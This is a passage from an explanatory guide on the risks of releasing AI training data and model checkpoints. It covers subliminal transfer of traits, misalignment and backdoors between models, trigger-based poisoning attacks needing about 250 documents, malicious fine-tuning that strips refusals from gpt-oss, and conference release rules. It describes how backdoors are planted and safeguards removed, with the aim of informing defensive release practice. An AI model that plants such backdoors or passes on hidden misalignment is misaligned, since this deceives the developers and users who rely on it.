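Cleaning the dataset also did not change the models already trained on it. An old version of Stable Diffusion stayed on Hugging Face until the day before the cleaned dataset was released, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Three months later, a case study published by Partnership on AI (2024) reported that models built on Stable Diffusion 1.5 were still the most popular way to generate abuse images in dark-web communities. It is uncertain how much the illegal images contributed to this. The model was also trained on adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children, and according to Thiel's report, it could combine the two.

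The same thing happened with NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images for training nudity detectors, which had been available since June 2019. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection later reported in *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* that it contained nearly 680 known or suspected abusive images of minors. The centre looked at 50 of the academic projects that had cited or used NudeNet. Thirteen had used the images, and 29 had used a classifier trained on them, so deleting the dataset would have left most of its influence in this sample in place.

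### Traits hidden in harmless-looking data

Some datasets have faults that even a careful reader cannot see. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described "subliminal learning", in which a model acquires a trait from another model's output even though the output is unrelated to the trait.

In their basic experiment, Cloud and colleagues told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls and asked it to continue sequences of random numbers. They removed anything that might refer to the trait, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same base model, the student, on the remaining sequences and asked it to name its favourite animal. They trained a control student on numbers generated without the owl instruction. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the students of owl-loving teachers chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Teachers that Cloud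 and colleagues had fine-tuned to be broadly misaligned also passed on their misalignment through numbers.

A simplified calculation shows why it matters that teacher and student share a base model. Suppose both start from the same weights, and fine-tuning has given the teacher its trait through a small weight change δ. For a given input, let J be the matrix that converts small weight changes into changes in output. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jδ. One training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJδ, where η is the learning rate. Comparing the direction of this step with δ gives

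δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

So the step never points away from the teacher's weights, whatever the input is about. If the two models have different base models, their weights don't correspond and the argument doesn't apply. In the original experiments, the preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

Later work found that a different base model makes transfer much less likely but doesn't rule it out. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of number experiments on small open models and counted the students that named the target animal with a higher probability than any control student. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students did so, and their median gain over the controls was 35.3 percentage points. When the two came from different model families, 14% did so, with a median gain of 2.5 points. A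 few pairs of separately trained models had much larger gains, including one of 61.1 points.

Other studies have extended the effect to new data and traits. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the number experiment with politicians as well as animals. Gisler and colleagues had the teacher paraphrase sentences it was given. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tried to pass on skills, cheating and a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. The teacher and student share a base model in every row of the table.

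| Study | Unrelated data | Trait | Result | Student learned from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and colleagues | Numbers | Choosing owls | +48 points | Text |
| van der Weijden and colleagues | Numbers | Naming Donald Trump | 0.06% in control, 78% in student | Text |
| Gisler and colleagues | Paraphrased sentences | Choosing dolphins | +19.1 points | Text |
| Dubiński and colleagues | Answers to everyday instructions | Counting letters correctly | 27.3% before, 59.8% after | Text |
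| Dubiński and colleagues | Numbers | Answering in French after a female name | 0.0% for male names, 23.5% for female names | Teacher's probabilities |
| Dubiński and colleagues | Numbers | Cheating at chess | 10.9% before, 58.3% after | Teacher's probabilities |

The last column matters to anyone who publishes data because most published datasets contain only the finished text. In the backdoor and chess experiments, the student instead learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to its 32 most likely next words or word pieces. With text alone, Dubiński and colleagues needed 4.5 million number sequences to pass on the backdoor, compared with 90,000 with probabilities. An ordinary text dataset is therefore less likely to carry such complex faults, but the letter-counting result shows that 11,000 innocuous answers can change a model's abilities.

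The effect is also inconsistent across models and training methods. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in one Ministral model, and a Qwen model became less likely to name some of the animals its teacher model favored. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter. Tang and colleagues did produce it by training all the weights, though in a model with only 160 million of them. Adapters are the usual way to fine-tune, so people who train on published data could still be affected even if the effect occurs only with adapters.

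Nief and colleagues found that the trait may show up only when the test resembles the training. One of their student models named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when given the same standard instructions as in training, but in 12.9% with no instructions. The original model's rate was 8.9%, so a test without those instructions could easily have missed the change.

Inspecting the data does not reliably help either. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for pandas from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where guessing would score 0.5. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a more promising method, which approximately recovers the teacher's hidden instruction from the data, even when students trained on those data barely change. The method would have to work for more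 than instructed preferences before publishers could rely on it.

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) provides some evidence against a snowball effect. It found that seven traits faded or held steady when models trained one another in a long chain. In the rare runs where a trait grew stronger, the model's writing got worse, which someone might at least notice.

### A few hundred poisoned documents

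Hidden faults can also be deliberate. In a poisoning attack, someone plants documents in a public source and waits for developers to train on them. The attack harms the developers and, above all, the users of their models.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random word pieces. The aim was to make the model write normally until the trigger appeared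 and then produce gibberish.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents and failed with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 420,000 of the 260 billion word pieces in the training data, or 0.00016%. If an attacker needed 0.1% of that data, as one earlier study assumed, they would have to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

The result also held for fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained a Llama model to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers raised the number of harmless ones from 1,000 to 100,000.

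The backdoor in the study made the model produce gibberish, which is a fairly mild fault, and the study did not test whether such backdoors survive realistic safety training. In a related experiment with a trigger that switched the model from English to German, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. The study therefore shows that planting a backdoor takes few documents, but it does not show that an attacker could get a dangerous one into a finished product.

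It does change how publishers should check their data. If 250 of N documents are poisoned, the chance that a random sample of n documents contains at least one of them is about

1 − (1 − 250/N)ⁿ

Someone who reads 1,000 documents out of ten million has a 2.5% chance of seeing a poisoned one. For a fine-tuning dataset of 100,000 examples, the chance is 92%. Reading a sample is therefore well worth doing for a typical research dataset, as long as the poisoned examples look wrong to a human reader.

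For web-scale data, a publisher can at least make later tampering visible. LAION computed hashes of its images in early 2023 so that nobody could swap in false ones behind the same links unnoticed. A year later it used these hashes to find the illegal images.

### Anthropic's red-teaming conversations

Some datasets are published because of the harmful text they contain. In 2022 Anthropic released 38,961 attacks its crowdworkers had made on chatbots, along with the chatbots' replies and scores for harmfulness. Ganguli and colleagues explained their reasons for the release in unusual detail.

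Publishing the red-teaming dataset was meant to encourage companies to share what they learn from red teaming. Other researchers could use the data to build safety classifiers, automate attacks and study where models fail. A smaller dataset of the same kind was already public and had proved useful. Few groups could afford to collect the data themselves, since the crowdworkers alone had cost at least $60,000 and the whole project at least ten times as much.

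They noted that releasing the data could let people train harmful models on it, that the text could hurt readers, and that it might reveal weaknesses in systems already in use. Their filter might also have missed some private information. They worried about bad press too, though that is a risk to the company rather than to the public. After consulting academics and representatives of three other companies, they decided that the benefits were greater, but they felt they had decided "in a vacuum" and would have preferred a neutral forum.

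The decision to publish looks right for most of the dataset. Building a classifier for harmful conversations requires examples of them, which a summary of the findings would not have provided. Among the roughly 3% of attacks that reviewers labelled, the most common categories were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying, and unethical acts such as lying. A malicious user could find plenty of such text elsewhere, as GPT-4chan had just shown. The high cost of collecting the data is a weaker reason to publish them than it seems, because data that are too expensive for a university to collect are also too expensive for many people who would misuse them.

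Publishing the answers about bombs and drugs, which nobody had checked, is harder to justify. Little would have been lost by removing them, since a hate speech classifier doesn't need them. The 2022 decision also doesn't justify publishing a current model's answers to the same questions, because those answers are far more likely to be correct.

Souly and colleagues published their finding about poisoning but withheld the code and data. Developers needed to know that a few hundred documents are enough to poison a model, and they could learn this without seeing the documents. Withholding the documents gives little protection, because the paper describes in a few lines how to make such documents, but other researchers also lose little for the same reason. A safety benefit justifies publishing harmful text when defenders need the text itself and attackers gain little from it. If defenders need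 only the finding, researchers can publish the paper without the harmful text.

### Changing the content before release

Filtering works best against material that someone has already identified. LAION concluded that automatic filters alone could not keep abuse images out of web-scale data, and recommends using hash lists from child-protection organisations. Broader filters discard a lot of good data. In the less strictly filtered version of its dataset, LAION removed about 29,000 entries for every known illegal link, partly to hide those links. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes a text filter that used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but also discarded many harmless documents.

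The effect of filtering a dataset depends on the kind of harm. According to Casper and colleagues, removing whole fields of technical knowledge from the original training data can make a model lastingly safer, although one attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective. Removing toxic text does not have this lasting effect. A publisher can therefore do some good by removing technical instructions, but removing insults mainly spares the readers and makes the dataset useless for studying insults. No content filter can be trusted to remove subliminal traits. Gisler and colleagues kept only paraphrases that a judge model scored above 0.95 out of 1 for faithfulness, and a model trained on them still picked up a love of dolphins, even when the sentences disparaged dolphins.

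Redaction removes private details and leaves the rest. Anthropic searched its conversations for patterns such as phone numbers, email addresses, birth dates, and American state codes followed by a postcode, and removed every match. This kind of search misses a name on its own or an address in Paris. Some matches were details the chatbot had invented, but Anthropic removed these too because it could not easily verify which details were real. Redaction particularly hinders research on how chatbots leak private information, because it removes the examples those researchers most need.

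Synthetic substitutes, which replace real people's text with text from a model, protect the original writers but may not reflect how people write or attack a system. They also make subliminal learning possible, so the publisher should test the model that generates the text and name both it and its base model in the dataset's description. Users can then avoid training the same base model on the data. Gisler and colleagues likewise suggest tracking where data come from and testing the model that produced them.

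Publishing prompts without answers keeps instructions away from casual readers, and many safety tests need only the prompts. But anyone with an uncensored model can generate the answers. Souly and colleagues did this with questions from StrongREJECT, a public safety test, using models with broken safeguards.

Withholding harmful answers from a dataset considerably limits what other researchers can do with it. They can't check whether the original judge scored the answers correctly, and they can't train a classifier to recognise harmful answers without generating new ones, which will differ from the originals. Publishing the score for each missing answer would let them recompute the totals but not check the judgements behind them. Withholding answers is most worthwhile when they contain expert knowledge or come from a model stronger than any with open weights. If a freely available model could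 write them just as well, withholding them hinders other researchers more than it hinders an attacker.

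## Testing a checkpoint and deciding whether to publish it

A team can measure much of a finished checkpoint's risk before sharing it. It makes sense to test ordinary use and harmful requests first, then estimate what an attacker could turn the checkpoint into, and finally check how much of that is already available elsewhere. The later stages take more work, and many research checkpoints don't need them in full. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that some of the ten most downloaded open text models are about 400 times larger than others, and that the ten shouldn't all face the same evaluation. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written by the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI, calls for only simplified testing of models well below the frontier (the strongest models of the day).

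### Ordinary use and harmful requests

The team should first compare the checkpoint with the base model to see what the fine-tuning changed. It should run both models itself with the same prompts and settings, since published scores often come from a different set-up. Besides the new task, it should test general skills and how often the model makes things up, which even good small models can do frequently. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's two open models, working without web access, answered 78.2% and 91.4% of a set of short factual questions wrongly.

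The team then gives both models the same harmful requests and counts the disagreements. Suppose the checkpoint complies with b requests that the base model refuses, and refuses c requests that the base model answers, out of n in total. Compliance has then risen by (b − c)/n, with a standard error of about

√(b + c) / n

With b = 30, c = 10 and n = 440, the rise is 4.5 points and the 95% margin is about 2.8 points. A team that compared only the two total scores could get a margin of nearly 6 points and might wrongly conclude that nothing had changed.

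An easy test can also miss a problem. On OpenAI's older test, gpt-oss-120b gave no unsafe answers to requests about non-violent crime. On a newer test with longer and more realistic conversations, only 69.2% of its answers in that category were safe. A fine-tuned model also needs to be tested on longer, realistic conversations, on jailbreaks (prompts written to get round refusals), and on prompts that resemble its own training data, where emergent misalignment is most likely to show.

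### What an attacker could turn it into

These tests measure the checkpoint as published, but anyone who downloads it can train away its refusals or teach it new skills. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) criticises earlier open releases for estimating harm only from how often the unmodified model refused.

For most fine-tuned models, the team can reason about the worst case without building anything dangerous. Let C(m, k) be the greatest harmful capability that an attacker with budget k could get out of model m. Publishing a checkpoint adds

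C(checkpoint, k) − max C(m, k)

where the maximum covers every model that is already public. If the result is zero or less, the attacker would do at least as well with another model. A checkpoint trained on court judgments gives an attacker no obvious head start over its public base model. The difference is worth measuring if the training data taught a technical skill with harmful uses, if the base model is not public, or if the checkpoint is stronger than existing open models.

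Measuring how dangerous someone could make a model by modifying it is difficult and rarely done. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing maliciously fine-tuned versions before release. Most research on attacks that modify a model covers only fine-tuning, although merging or compressing a model can also weaken its safeguards. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, it remains unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously. A failed attempt to make a model dangerous therefore does not show that other attempts would fail.

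### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues trained private versions of the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. These were the two areas where OpenAI thought extra training might plausibly push the model over its "High" risk threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The researchers assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

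The biology tests compared the modified gpt-oss with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3. The cybersecurity tests compared it only with o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, so a modified gpt-oss that did no better than o3 would probably be below High too.

Training the model to stop refusing reduced refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0% and left its general abilities intact. The table shows how the versions with additional training in biology or cybersecurity performed.

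| Test | Modified gpt-oss | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-on biology knowledge, multiple choice | One point above o3, similar to Kimi K2 | 80%, above the model |
| Errors in published lab protocols | Below o3, slightly above DeepSeek R1 | 54%, above the model |
| Long answers about biological threats | Below o3, level with the three open models | About 20%, below the model |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | Below o3, clearly above the three open models | 36.4%, above the model |
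| Four outside biology tests, average | Similar to o3, 3–5 points above DeepSeek R1 | No single figure |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | 3 points below o3 | Not measured |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | 0%, the same as o3 | Not measured |

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and training the model to search the web, but neither helped much in cybersecurity. There, the model managed its time badly, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches, and training on hacking puzzles did little to fix these general weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level ones.

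OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the modified model did not reach High. OpenAI also found that on most biology tests, at least one existing open model scored at or near gpt-oss's level. Both findings supported the release. Three outside reviewers examined the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including 9 of the 12 marked urgent.

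Only gpt-oss received the malicious training, so the comparison probably overstated its danger relative to other open models, a bias that favoured caution. But Wallace and colleagues had fairly little training data and used simple tools, so a better-equipped attacker might have produced a more dangerous model than their worst case. OpenAI also set the threshold, chose its own model as the ceiling and made the final judgement.

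### How the comparison has aged

Open models have improved greatly since then. In 2025, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete OpenAI's simulated attacks unaided. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model did about as well as a closed model Anthropic had released in June, though neither completed the hardest network.

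Open models still trail closed ones in cyber ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that they were four to seven months behind in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure, based on an index from the research group Epoch AI. The gap looks larger on some tasks. In July, British and American government testers asked Moonshot's Kimi K3 to exploit 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser. It scored 32.2%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that this was still a record for an open model and that Kimi K3's safeguards did not block the attacks.

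The biology tests are probably less reassuring now too. In 2025, every model did worse than the experts at finding errors in lab protocols. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that leading models now outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting lab work, and that open models lag behind leading models by four to eight months overall.

A team that wants to use OpenAI's argument today therefore has to redo both parts of it. It is now easier to show that a new model adds little to what is available, because the available models are much stronger, but harder to show that the new model is safe in absolute terms. Wallace and colleagues expected this and warned that even small open models might reach High if progress continued.

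### Marginal risk in six steps

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) offers a six-step method for assessing how much an open model adds to the risk of deliberate misuse, compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. The table applies the six steps to two invented examples: a small model fine-tuned to answer medical questions and a model fine-tuned to break into computer systems.

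| Step | Medical question-answering model | Offensive security model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat: who would misuse the model, and how | A poisoner looking for advice, or a seller of false cures | Lone hackers, criminal groups or states attacking networks |
| 2. Describe the risk without open models | Textbooks and websites already contain most of the facts | Attackers already have automated tools for finding and exploiting flaws |
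| 3. Describe the existing defences | Controls on drugs, poisons and pathogens | Layered security, software updates, rewards for reporting flaws |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | Compare with the base model on hazardous biology and chemistry | Compare with the best open models on the same tasks and with the same tools |
| 5. Ask how easily society could defend against the added risk | Probably little new to defend against | Defenders can use the model to find flaws, if they can fix them in time |
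| 6. State the uncertainties and assumptions | The training data contain no specialist work on pathogens | Defenders keep up with attackers, and the tests resemble real attacks |

The medical model probably adds very little misuse risk. The team can check this with a test of hazardous knowledge, but should choose the test carefully. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on one popular multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge, while random guessing scores 25%. A model can therefore score well above chance without knowing any biology.

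A low marginal risk doesn't mean the medical model is safe to rely on, because the method covers only deliberate misuse. The more likely harm is that a patient trusts a wrong answer. To assess that harm, the right comparison is with what the patient would otherwise use. On a set of difficult health conversations, gpt-oss-120b scored 30.0 and the smaller gpt-oss-20b scored 10.8. If the new model gives worse advice than a free general model that runs on the same computer, anyone who switches to the new model is worse off. The team could still publish it for research, along with the comparison results, but shouldn't offer it to patients.

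Whether to publish the security model is harder to decide. In an example from February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws. They knew of no successful malicious use, and assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Open models can now do much more than find flaws. Publishing a weak security model may still add little risk, but now mainly because attackers can download a stronger one.

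The gpt-oss results suggest that a small model trained on hacking puzzles will not add much to what open models can already do. If tests show that it exploits real flaws better than the strongest open models, or matches them on a much cheaper computer, the team should withhold the weights at least until defenders have had time to use the model.

Small fine-tuned models can add serious risk, as another example from Kapoor and colleagues shows. People had long used Photoshop to make fake sexual images of others without their consent. Open image models that were not at the frontier could be fine-tuned to depict a particular person, and once somebody had shared such a model, others could use it with little skill. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable.

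Kapoor and colleagues examined seven studies of the misuse of open models and found that six skipped some of the steps. They also acknowledge that the method can't anticipate unknown kinds of harm or weigh a release's risks against its benefits, so a team still has to decide whether the benefits justify the risks.

### When small increases add up

Many releases that each add a negligible risk can together add a large risk. Suppose a rule lets developers publish any model that scores no more than two points above the best open model on a test of dangerous skills. After ten releases, the best open model could score 20 points higher without anyone breaking the rule.

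Something similar happened during OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss. SecureBio, an outside organisation, found that the modified version generally did better on biology tasks than DeepSeek R1, then the strongest open model. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out before OpenAI finished the assessment, and gpt-oss no longer stood out next to them, though it was no less dangerous than before.

Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk. A fixed limit on what any open model may do would stop the gradual climb in the example, because earlier releases would not raise the limit. But this works only if every leading developer respects the limit. Once one of them has published a model above it, a developer who withholds a weaker model achieves little.

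The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends that developers periodically review whether the overall trend in capabilities should change their threshold for release. It also bases the tolerable level of risk partly on how well society can withstand attacks. For example, a model does less damage if software companies fix flaws faster. This approach is reasonable in principle, but a team releasing a single checkpoint can hardly judge whether defences everywhere are keeping up. Governments or testing institutes that see many releases are better placed to do that.

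The objection is strongest against frontier developers and weaker against those who publish ordinary research models. An attacker who wants the most capable model will use the best one available, however many weaker models are published. Weaker models matter when they make a harmful skill cheaper or easier to use, as the fine-tuned image models did. A small team should therefore mainly ask whether its model would let more people use a harmful skill.

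### Making the decision

The same framework sorts models into three zones. A developer can fully release a green model, because the risk would be acceptable even if somebody removed its refusals or fine-tuned it to do harm. The developer should release a yellow model only to selected users or in stages, and should not release a red one until they have reassessed it. For the medical model, full release is reasonable once the team has tested its advice. The security model might be green or yellow, depending on how it compares with the best open models.

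If the evidence is unclear, it is usually better to wait, because a team cannot take back a model once it is published. But waiting keeps other researchers from checking or building on the work, so the team should decide what further test would resolve the uncertainty and when to run it. It should also repeat the affected tests after any material change to the training data, the method or the tools the model can use.

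### Making weights harder to misuse

A team that is unhappy with its worst-case estimate might try to make the checkpoint resist harmful modification. So far, this has mostly failed for models that are already trained. Casper and colleagues report that developers often describe defences that withstand thousands of training examples, but when other researchers attack those defences, even the best fail within several hundred weight updates. The more durable defences also tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

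O'Brien and colleagues had more success by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, or 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. A milder version used a small classifier to check the flagged documents in the final stage, which reduced the share of documents removed there from 9.36% to 4.96%.

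The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with earlier defences, and showed no loss of unrelated knowledge. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text did not restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid a defence added after training. A filtered base model is therefore attractive for fine-tuning, since harmless training is less likely to undo its protection.

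The protection has limits. The attack took only about 17 hours on two data-centre processors, and a determined attacker could run a longer one. Casper and colleagues doubt that resisting thousands of training steps is a meaningful barrier when an attack may cost tens of dollars, although the attacker must also find suitable training data.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on biology questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding a second defence largely prevented this, but no model withstood an attack that combined retraining with such passages. The researchers also trained models on false information about biological threats. This often made the filtered models score higher on the hazardous-knowledge tests, perhaps because they learned enough biological vocabulary to guess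 better.

The data filtering for gpt-oss did not work well. OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half, but the model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. Half the data is probably still enough for a large model to learn from. Casper and colleagues conclude that the details of the filtering matter, but developers rarely say how much they removed. The researchers also cite a case where filtering failed on narrow scientific topics, and question whether a filter could separate offensive from defensive security, because the two rely on much of the same knowledge.

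A team that fine-tunes an existing model cannot change what the base model learned, but it can choose a base model with filtered training data and avoid teaching back the knowledge that was filtered out. A specialist biology dataset might reintroduce that knowledge, even if the team compiled it for a good purpose.

### Models made to misbehave on purpose

Some researchers train a model to behave badly so they can study how the bad behavior develops. A poor safety score is then the intended result, and the decision to publish depends more on who needs the weights and what else the model can do.

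OpenAI withheld its modified versions of gpt-oss and described the training only in general terms. This was clearly right, because publishing the models would have given attackers a ready-made version of the worst case the study was meant to estimate. Without the models and full training details, other researchers cannot fully check the scores. OpenAI partly made up for this by showing its reviewers unpublished details and letting SecureBio test a modified model.

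The creator of GPT-4chan, by contrast, put the model online. Anyone could then check how it behaved or use it to produce abuse. O'Brien and colleagues also published their models, including the unfiltered one that had learned the hazardous biology. Nobody had trained that model to misbehave, but the release shows how useful published weights can be. Other researchers can compare models that differ mainly in their training data and study what the missing documents changed. The risk is small because the models are not competitive with the best ones of their size.

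Researchers don't always need the original weights to replicate a finding, as work on emergent misalignment shows. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, so they had no weights to publish for that model, but they did release the weights of an open Qwen model they had trained on insecure code. Other teams learned how much the effect varies by training more open models, which they couldn't have learned from a single published checkpoint. To test whether a finding holds generally, researchers mostly need the data and the method. They need the weights to check a claim about what happens inside a particular model, especially since another training run can produce a model that behaves differently.

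There is a fairly good case for publishing a small model that is merely hostile or deceptive, because attackers can already get uncensored models. The greater danger is that somebody uses the model, or merges it into another, without knowing that it was deliberately trained to misbehave. Its name and model card should both state this. Clear labeling matters even more for a model with a backdoor, which may pass every ordinary test, so the publisher should release the trigger with the model.

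If the model has a harmful skill that existing open models lack, its developers should withhold the model and let outside testers examine it privately. They should be at least as careful with the training data, which could teach the same skill to stronger models released later.

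## What conferences and laws require

Conference reviewers are often the first outsiders to ask a research team how it handled a checkpoint's risks. Conferences mostly require authors to describe their precautions, but can reject or withdraw a paper in serious cases. Laws carry heavier penalties, but most AI laws target developers far larger than a team that fine-tunes an existing model.

### The NeurIPS Code of Ethics

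NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, sets its rules on release in a Code of Ethics. Its handbook for authors and reviewers states that authors should release models with a high risk of misuse "with necessary safeguards to allow for controlled use of the model" (NeurIPS, 2026). One such safeguard is making users agree to a code of conduct before they get access. The Code does not define a high risk, so authors are the first to judge whether their model poses one.

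Anyone who releases data or a model should attach a licence that states the intended use and limitations of what they release. Authors must also respect the licences of the datasets they use, and should confirm with the creators that a dataset is still available. If the creators have taken it down, authors should stop using it, except to audit or criticise it. For example, LAION withdrew the original LAION-5B because it linked to abuse images, so a team that trains on an old copy can breach the Code even if its own model is harmless.

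The NeurIPS Code of Ethics has few outright bans. The conference does not accept research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal, and it prohibits circulating work that builds on or facilitates illegal activity.

The penalties can be severe for an academic. NeurIPS can reject a paper, revoke its publication status, inform the authors' institutions and give their names to other conferences. It can open an investigation at any time, even after publication. None of these penalties removes a checkpoint from circulation. The paper checklist links to the standalone page where NeurIPS publishes the Code. That page mentions only rejection, so authors who read nothing else may not know about the other penalties.

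### The safeguards question

Every NeurIPS paper includes a checklist of 16 questions, which authors answer with "Yes", "No" or "N/A" and a short justification. For question 11, authors state whether the paper describes safeguards for the responsible release of data or models with a high risk of misuse, such as pre-trained language models, image generators and scraped datasets. "N/A" means that the paper poses no such risk.

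The guidance under the question suggests usage rules, access restrictions or safety filters. It also tells authors who scraped data from the internet to describe how they avoided releasing unsafe images. NeurIPS acknowledges that many papers need no safeguards and that effective ones are hard to provide. It asks only for a good-faith effort. Authors do not have to report a safety test, compare the checkpoint with its base model or estimate what an attacker could turn it into.

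NeurIPS requires the checklist but tells reviewers that a "No" is typically not a reason to reject a paper and that they should reward authors for being open about possible harms. This is sensible, because punishing a "No" would push authors to claim that their work has no risks. But a team can therefore admit to having no safeguards and still publish both the paper and the model.

### Metadata and gated data

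Papers that introduce a dataset often go to the NeurIPS Evaluations and Datasets track, which has stricter rules. The track's reviewing guidelines (NeurIPS, 2026) require a valid Croissant file, which describes the dataset in a standard machine-readable format. Authors must also complete a minimum set of "Responsible AI" fields, such as known biases, personal or sensitive information, intended uses and social impact.

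Software checks that the links work and the fields are present, and reviewers judge whether the contents are adequate. Before review began, the organisers rejected submissions that clearly lacked a valid file, and they may do the same when a field contains only placeholder text.

NeurIPS requires that all reviewers be able to open a dataset when it is submitted, without asking the lead researcher personally. It allows gated access only in rare cases, when ethics or the public interest makes it necessary and an "established and efficient" process checks people's credentials. A team that plans to approve requests by email would probably not meet this requirement. If the dataset is dangerous, the team needs a working system for controlling access before the submission deadline.

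The track also requires authors to release their code if their main contribution is a reusable tool, such as a program that generates data. If they don't, reviewers should reject the paper unless the authors have a convincing justification.

### How an ethics review starts

In the main track, a reviewer or area chair (who oversees reviews for a group of papers) can flag a possible breach of the Code. Ethics reviewers then comment on the paper, and the authors can respond. Ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper. The programme chairs can reject it on ethical grounds, whatever its scientific merit, but only in extreme cases.

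Reviewers in the NeurIPS Evaluations and Datasets track should flag a paper only if it appears to raise an issue under the Code of Ethics and they can't confidently judge how serious the issue is or suggest a remedy. NeurIPS gives the example of a dataset for testing child-safety guardrails that seems to lack appropriate gated access. Reviewers should call in an expert if they don't know good practice in that field, and otherwise tell the authors what to fix.

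This saves the experts' time, but a reviewer who is confident and wrong won't consult them. The review can also come too late. NeurIPS allows authors to post preprints before review, so the weights may already be public when an ethics reviewer first reads about them.

### The ACL Rolling Review checklist

ACL Rolling Review handles peer review for the main conferences on language processing. It uses its own *ARR Responsible NLP Research checklist*, which is largely based on an earlier NeurIPS checklist. The two now differ in several ways that matter when releasing a model or dataset.

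| Matter | NeurIPS | ACL Rolling Review |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | One question on positive and negative impacts | One question on potential risks |
| Safeguards | A separate question | No separate question, but the guidance lists gated release as a possible mitigation |
| Intended use | Part of the licence and documentation | A separate question, for both borrowed and new material |
| Personal or offensive content | Covered mainly by the Code of Ethics | A separate question on how authors checked for it and protected people |
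| A "No" answer | Typically not grounds for rejection | Not grounds for rejection if the authors justify it |
| Missing explanations | Reviewers may raise them | Rejection before review if authors systematically fail to explain their answers |

The question on intended use is particularly relevant to fine-tuning because ACL Rolling Review expects material derived from research-only data to stay in research. A team that fine-tunes a model on such data and offers the checkpoint for commercial use would go against this guidance, even if the base model's licence allowed commercial use.

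### Three answers to one question

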